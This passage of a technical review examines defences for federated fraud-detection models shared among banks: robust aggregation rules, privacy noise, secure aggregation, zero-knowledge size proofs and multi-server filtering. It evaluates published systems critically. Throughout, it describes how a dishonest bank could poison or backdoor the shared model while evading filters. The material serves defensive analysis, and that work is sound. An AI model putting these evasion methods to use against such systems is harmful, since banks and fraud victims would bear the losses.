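The comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage. The median isn't designed for a malicious majority. FLTrust and loss-based rejection used the same reference set as FedGuard, which was only 0.01% of each dataset, or about seven images for ten digits and five for 43 kinds of traffic sign.

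One of FedGuard's results is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the experiment. In a test on images of digits with eight participants, seven of them malicious, FedGuard rejected every malicious model and reached 84.8% accuracy. But under the stated division of the data, one participant usually gets nearly all the images of a given digit. The only honest participant should therefore have lacked images of most digits, and seven shared images could not have made up for this. The data may have been divided more evenly than the paper describes.

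None of the seven attacks was designed to defeat FedGuard. A participant could learn the shared examples correctly and poison the rest of its training. A backdoor seems especially suited to this because it doesn't change ordinary predictions. FedGuard looks promising for banks with different data, but it needs to be tested on fraud data and against an attacker who knows how it works.

### FedFraud: weighting banks by reliability

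FedFraud, the method with an F1 of 0.90 on pieces of the ULB card data, weights each bank by how reliable its updates are. Alhasawi and colleagues call this "trust-aware" aggregation. Their abstract reports scores for detection and for resistance to gradient reconstruction, but no tests with poisoned updates or adaptive attackers. The F1 of 0.90 is evidence that the method can handle uneven data, but it doesn't show whether the method can stop a dishonest bank.

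A bank could also exploit reliability weights by sending honest updates until it had earned a high weight and then adding small errors. If the measure of reliability is based on agreement with other banks, it would also reduce the weight of a bank that has seen a new fraud before the others.

FedFraud lets banks send updates whenever they are ready, so the server may not have five updates from the same round to compare, which makes filtering harder. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that existing defences for such asynchronous training either remain vulnerable to advanced attacks or make unrealistic assumptions about the server. Their system, SecureAFL, discards anomalous updates, estimates what the missing participants would have sent, and then combines the updates with a rule such as the median. For a few banks that can all join every round, waiting for everyone would be simpler.

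### Testing the model at each bank

Each bank can test a new shared model on confirmed frauds held out of training before adopting it, and keep the previous version if the new one does worse. The test records never have to leave the bank, and banks have far more of them than the handful of images that made loss-based rejection unreliable in the FedGuard study.

The test should report results separately for each type of fraud. Suppose a bank has 200 held-out frauds and the old model catches 160 of them. If the new model catches 156, the difference could easily be chance. But if 20 of the frauds are investment scams, and the new model catches only 4 of those while the old one caught 16, something has probably gone wrong, even if better results on other types hide the drop in the total.

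The server can also test the unusual update of 3.0 by building two candidate models, one with it and one without, and having every bank evaluate both. Banks that haven't seen the new fraud cannot measure the benefit, but they can check that the update does not damage their own detection. The fourth bank can check whether the model without its update misses the new fraud. A dishonest bank could lie about its results, so the banks should not let one member's report decide what the others adopt.

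Such tests are good at finding general damage but weak against backdoors, whose pattern may not appear in any bank's past frauds. A bank can look for some backdoors by taking known frauds, varying details that a criminal controls, such as the amount and the time, and checking for sudden drops in the score, but it can't try every combination.

### Keeping a local model and a way back

A bank can also score payments with a local model that other members cannot poison. If it investigates payments that either model scores as risky, a backdoor in the shared model works only on frauds that the local model also misses. Using both models produces more alerts, so the bank must raise each model's threshold if the number of investigators stays the same. The bank must train the local model separately, because a copy adapted from the shared model could inherit its backdoor.

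It also lets the bank leave the shared model at short notice, though leaving would be hardest for the banks that gain most from the federation. In the Japanese trial on victims' payments, leaving would have reduced the share of frauds caught by at most 6 percentage points, whereas in the NVIDIA simulation F1 would have fallen by more than a quarter.

To undo an attack, the banks need signed records of who sent which update and a copy of the model from every round. A small network can easily store this much data. If each update takes 50 kilobytes, five banks produce 5 megabytes of updates over 20 rounds. It is safer to return to the last model from before the attack and repeat the later rounds without the attacker. Subtracting the attacker's updates from the final model isn't enough, because the other banks trained on models that already contained them.

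This depends on knowing when the attack began. Victims of some scams take years to report them, so a backdoor could remain in use long after the banks had stopped examining the period when it was planted. Anyone who steals the stored updates can also try to reconstruct payments from them. The banks have to weigh that risk against the ability to investigate when they decide how long to keep the updates.

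### Knowing the members

Staff at five banks can discuss a suspicious update, which isn't practical in a federation of a million phones. When the filter flags an update of 3.0, the server can hold it back while its operator asks the bank for an explanation. The bank might describe a new scam and show an independent auditor the confirmed cases, or it might discover an intruder or a mistake in converting its labels. For a small federation, a robust rule is therefore more useful for starting an investigation than for filtering updates automatically. The delay matters little if the banks train weekly, though criminals may exploit the new fraud in the meantime.

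A contract can make this possible by requiring members to keep evidence, answer such questions and accept audits. It can also limit the harm from a single bank in ways that do not depend on statistics. An auditor can check the number of records a bank reports, and the members can cap any one bank's share of the average. Each bank can require two employees to approve changes to confirmed fraud labels, and separate the people who handle labels from those who send updates. These controls also work against bribed employees and intruders.

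To ask a bank about an unusual update, someone must be able to see which bank sent it. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this, so a federation that uses it needs another way to check the updates.

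## Can a federation hide the updates and still check them?

A robust rule has to compare the banks' updates, but secure aggregation keeps the server from seeing them. In the earlier example, four honest banks sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and an attacker sent −10. If all five mask their values, the server gets only the total, −4.0. It would get the same total if each had sent −0.8, so it cannot take a median or find the outlier. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) adds that the conflict is harder to resolve when participants' data differ. The remedies for differing data, such as averaging each update with its nearest neighbours, also need the distances between individual updates.

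Homomorphic encryption lets the server add hidden numbers with little computation, but comparing them takes more. As Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, an ordinary program can stop comparing two numbers at the first digit that differs, but on hidden numbers it must process every digit, because stopping early would reveal something about them. Comparing every pair among five banks for each of 2,500 weights takes 25,000 such comparisons per round.

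### What privacy noise does to a filter

If the banks add noise for differential privacy instead, the server can see each noisy update, but the noise hides the differences that a filter relies on. Suppose each bank clips its update to a maximum length of 3 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to each of 2,500 weights. The noise then has a length of about 0.6 × √2,500 = 30, ten times that maximum.

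Before noise is added, two honest updates are at most 6 apart. Afterwards, any two are about 42 apart, and the real difference between the banks changes that distance by less than 1. A bank with a new fraud therefore no longer stands out, but the wider spread also makes an attacker harder to detect. An attacker can skip the noise and send an update of length 30 in one harmful direction. That update is also about 42 from every other update, so a rule based on distances, such as Krum, has no basis for rejecting it. With five equal banks, it moves the average by 6 in that direction, while the four honest banks together can move it by at most 2.4.

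Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when every participant adds its own noise. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) proved a lower limit on the error of any method that is both private in this sense and robust. The limit includes a term that appears only when both properties are required.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, studied the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. In their upper bound on a quantity that controls this gap, the noise is multiplied by

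√(1 + *d*/*h*)

where *d* is the number of weights and *h* the number of honest participants. For a network with 2,500 weights, this factor is about 25 with four honest banks and 1.9 with a thousand honest phones. The bound describes the worst case, but it suggests that small federations suffer most. Boudou and colleagues also found that the gap shrinks again once the noise is strong enough to stop attackers from detecting individual records. That helps less than it may seem, because a model can close the gap by doing equally badly on old and new data.

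### Clipping, noise and a trimmed mean together

Nayak tested this combination in a method called DP-BR-FedAvg. Each institution clips its update to a length of 3 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to every weight, as in the example above. The server then takes a trimmed mean. In this experiment, described earlier, five of 20 simulated institutions reverse and double their updates. The recall values below are again calculated from the accuracy, F1 and class sizes.

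| Method | Accuracy | F1 on the rarer class | Approximate recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 0.841 | 0.722 | 69% |
| Plain averaging | 0.677 | 0.030 | 2% |
| Clipping and noise, plain averaging | 0.663 | 0.024 | 1% |
| Trimmed mean, no noise | 0.767 | 0.393 | 25% |
| DP-BR-FedAvg | 0.651 | 0.119 | 8% |

Nayak points out that DP-BR-FedAvg has about four times the F1 of plain averaging under attack. It is still a very poor detector. Only about a quarter of its alerts are correct, while random flagging would be correct about 30% of the time because 30% of records belong to the rarer class. Adding clipping and noise to the trimmed mean cut its F1 by more than two-thirds.

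The privacy gained in return is weak. Nayak's approximate formula gives an epsilon of about 9 for this experiment, but it assumes each institution has a one in twenty chance of joining a round, whereas all 20 join every round. A standard calculation for full participation gives an epsilon of about 900, which is no meaningful guarantee. Nayak uses the formula only for illustration and recommends a proper privacy accountant for real systems. The guarantee would cover an institution's whole contribution, not just a single payment.

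The method loses its accuracy advantage over noise with plain averaging as the noise increases and epsilon falls below about 10 on Nayak's scale. Its trimmed mean also breaks down when the share of attackers nears 30%, which is the share of values it drops at each end. These limits come from synthetic data and a crude attack. An attacker who hid within the noise would probably succeed with fewer participants.

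Noise that partly cancels could do less damage. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) describes CafCor, a method in which each pair of participants shares a secret seed. They use it to generate noise that one adds and the other subtracts, as with masks, but small enough for a filter to work. Each participant also adds a little independent noise, which stays in the total and protects the finished model. In tests on images of digits and clothing, accuracy with few attackers came close to that of a system in which a trusted server adds the noise. However, if the filter drops one bank, the noise that bank shared with the others no longer cancels.

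### Proving that a hidden update is small

A bank can also prove that its update is within a size limit without revealing the update. It first publishes a commitment, which hides the update's values and prevents the bank from changing them later. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that the hidden values are within the limit and reveals nothing else about them.

Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, use the fact that every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares. To show that a value *x* is no larger than *B*, the bank finds four whole numbers that satisfy

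*B*² = *x*² + *a*₁² + *a*₂² + *a*₃² + *a*₄²

If the limit is 5 and the bank's value is 3, the bank needs squares that add up to 25 − 9 = 16, such as 2² + 2² + 2² + 2². An attacker with a value of −10 would need squares that add up to 25 − 100 = −75, which is impossible in ordinary arithmetic. But cryptographic arithmetic wraps round. If it wraps at 101, −75 becomes 26, which is 5² + 1², so the attacker would pass the check. The bank therefore also has to prove that its numbers are too small for the sum to wrap.

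Armadillo uses such proofs to limit both the length of the whole update and the size of each weight. On one thread of a recent Apple processor, the proofs took about two seconds for roughly 2,000 weights and 15 seconds for 16,000, so they would be practical for a small fraud-detection network. The rest of the system suits phones better than banks because it relies on a committee of participants to unlock the total, and the paper's security settings require a committee of more than 255 members.

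*RoFL*, an earlier system, adds similar proofs to the masking protocol that Google designed for phones. Ma and colleagues criticise *RoFL* because the server must abandon the round when it detects cheating. That is a serious drawback with thousands of phones, but five banks could stop the round and call the bank concerned.

The proof stops an attacker from overwhelming the average with one huge update. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) showed that without a size limit, one participant among 30 or 40 could plant a backdoor in a single round by enlarging its update 30 to 100 times. A size limit prevented this. The paper sets the limit at 1.5 times the median size that participants report. In the five-bank example, the sizes are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 3.0 and 10, so the limit is 1.65. The attacker can then send −1.65, but the bank with the new fraud can send only 1.65, so the two updates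 cancel.

A small update can still carry a backdoor. Lycklama and colleagues tested an attacker who took part in every round and obeyed the size limit. A backdoor targeting common images, such as ordinary handwritten 7s, worked less than 10% of the time, but one targeting rare images, such as 7s written in the European style, worked half the time after 75 rounds on digits and 500 rounds on photographs. Honest participants had too few examples of the rare images to correct the model, as is also the case with unusual fraud patterns.

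They consider this acceptable for phones, because the server is unlikely to pick the same attacker round after round. A bank takes part in every round, and in a small federation its share of the average is far larger than the roughly 3% the attacker had in these tests. When 26.7% of participants were malicious, even the backdoor for common digits worked more than half the time. A fraud model that trains for only 20 rounds would give the attacker less time, but the banks will keep retraining it.

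Besides proving the size of its update, a bank could prove that it carried out the training step correctly. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) mentions proofs of this kind. They would rule out an invented update, but an insider who had relabelled frauds as legitimate could still train correctly on the false labels and pass the check.

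### Filtering updates that no single party can read

Several servers can apply a robust rule together even though none of them can read the updates. *PRECAD* (2021) has each participant split its update into two random-looking numbers. With arithmetic that wraps round at 100, a bank could split 3 into 58 and 45 and send one to each of two servers. Together, the servers check that the bank clipped its update, and they learn nothing else about it unless they collude. Like a size proof, this check only limits the update's size, so it also lets small backdoors through.

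*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and runs Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust on hidden updates. The participants encrypt their updates so that decryption requires all the servers together, and multiply them by a secret random number. The servers then decrypt the multiplied values and sort and compare them as ordinary numbers. If the secret number is 7, the five banks' values become 6.3, 7.0, 7.7, 21 and −70. Their order is unchanged, and dividing the trimmed mean of 7.0 by 7 gives the right answer, 1.0.

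This avoids the slow encrypted comparisons, and Kasyap and colleagues report that their system is up to ten times as fast as a leading two-server design. The updates stay private as long as one server is honest. However, multiplying every value by the same number doesn't hide their ratios, so in this simple version the servers would still learn, for example, that one bank's value was three times another's.

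*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* calls it unrealistic to assume that servers won't collude when a single company runs the federation. The assumption is more plausible for banks, because a central bank could run one server and an industry association another. But filtering hidden updates produces the same errors as filtering visible ones. A trimmed mean still drops the 3.0 from the bank with the new fraud, and nobody can see that it was dropped and ask the bank for an explanation.

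*SLVR* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a similar protocol, in which the servers measure how each participant's update changes the model's accuracy on other participants' private test records. This could expose general damage to the model without revealing the update or the records. Like the banks' own tests, it would not reliably find a backdoor.

Secure hardware is simpler. The banks send their updates to an enclave, which decrypts them, applies any rule the banks have agreed on and releases only the result. The attestation report shows which program ran, but not whether the rule chose the right updates. The banks also can't mask their updates first, because a filter needs the real values, so a successful attack on the hardware would expose every bank's update.

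Lesaignoux and colleagues instead let the server see all the updates and have it prove to the banks that it filtered and averaged them correctly. The filter excludes updates whose direction differs too much from the combined update. Attacks reduced accuracy by less than 4% on average, and the server could produce the proofs within minutes. This suits banks that trust the operator to see their updates but worry that it might secretly leave one out. The proofs conceal which updates the filter rejected, which makes it harder for attackers to learn the filter's threshold. But an honest bank wouldn't learn that the filter had rejected its update.

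### Small groups and the DSFL system

If the banks use secure aggregation within small groups, the server sees each group's total and can compare the groups. It can reject a suspicious group but cannot identify which member caused the problem, so it also loses the honest members' updates. Five banks are too few because splitting them into a pair and a group of three gives the server only two averages, and it cannot tell which is wrong if they disagree. Three groups of three would need nine banks, and members of smaller groups could work out each other's updates from the group's total.

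Panth and Nigam use groups mainly to reduce communication in DSFL, a system for cross-bank fraud detection published in April 2026. (*DSFL* (2025) describes a two-server design with the same name.) Banks join a new random group, or shard, in each round and exchange masks only within it. In the experiment, ten simulated banks formed two shards of five, which reduced the number of pairs that share a key from 45 to 20. Sharding also makes collusion easier, because four banks working with the server can uncover the update of the fifth bank in their shard. Without shards, it would take all nine other banks.

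Their privacy proof covers only one round. Because the shards change between rounds, the server can combine totals from different rounds, as in the three-bank example earlier. If the updates barely changed, nine suitable groupings would be enough to calculate all ten banks' updates. The published formula also assigns each bank to a shard independently, although the paper describes shards of fixed size. With ten banks and two shards, the formula would leave one bank alone in a shard in about 2% of rounds, and that bank's update would have no masks.

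DSFL checks updates by having each bank send an integrity tag. After the banks have fixed their updates, the server publishes a list of random numbers. Each bank multiplies its masked update by this list, weight by weight, and adds up the results to get its tag. If the masked update is (24, 20) and the random numbers are (3, 5), the tag is 24 × 3 + 20 × 5 = 172. If someone later changes the 24 to 25, the sum becomes 175 and no longer matches the tag.

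The tag does not stop poisoning, because a dishonest bank can calculate a correct tag for a poisoned update and the server will accept it. Panth and Nigam acknowledge this, but they also describe the tag as resistance to active poisoning. The tag doesn't show that the update is well formed either, because a bank that used the wrong masks could still send a matching tag. The server already has both the masked update and the random numbers, so it could calculate the tag itself. The check therefore catches changes made after the bank calculated the tag, which an ordinary digital signature would also catch.

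The other results need similar care:

- **Detection.** On the ULB card data, the joint model found 91.2% of frauds, compared with an average of 68% for local models. The test set had about 98 frauds, so these figures correspond to roughly 89 and 67. The paper gives no precision or number of false alarms. It also reports that the joint model correctly flagged $120,450 of payments that local models would have approved, which cannot be right if these were frauds, because all 492 frauds in the dataset add up to only about €60,000.
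- **Speed.** Aggregation for 1,000 participants takes 12.4 seconds, about 34 times faster than the 420.5 seconds for Paillier encryption. Panth and Nigam extrapolated both times from ten participants and left out network delays. Few bank federations will come anywhere near 1,000 members.
- **Dropouts.** The abstract reports 99% "recovery fidelity" when 20% of banks drop out, without defining the term. In the experiments, the server rebuilt the missing masks in under 0.8 seconds, and the AUPRC was not significantly different from a run without dropouts. But DSFL lacks the second mask that Bonawitz and colleagues added, so the server can read an update that arrives late.

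### Opening an update after the fact

A small federation could hide updates in normal rounds and open them only when something goes wrong. Each bank would publish a commitment to its update, with a proof that the committed update is the one it masked. If the banks' tests later showed that the shared model had become worse at detecting investment scams, their contract could require every member to open its commitments for the relevant rounds to an independent auditor. The auditor could then apply any filter to the unmasked updates and question any bank whose update looked unusual. A dishonest bank could not substitute a harmless update, because it would not match the commitment.

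Opened updates could expose payments, as stored updates can, so the contract would have to limit who sees them. The banks would also have to notice the damage before opening the updates, and if their tests missed a backdoor, they might not learn of it until its victims reported the losses.
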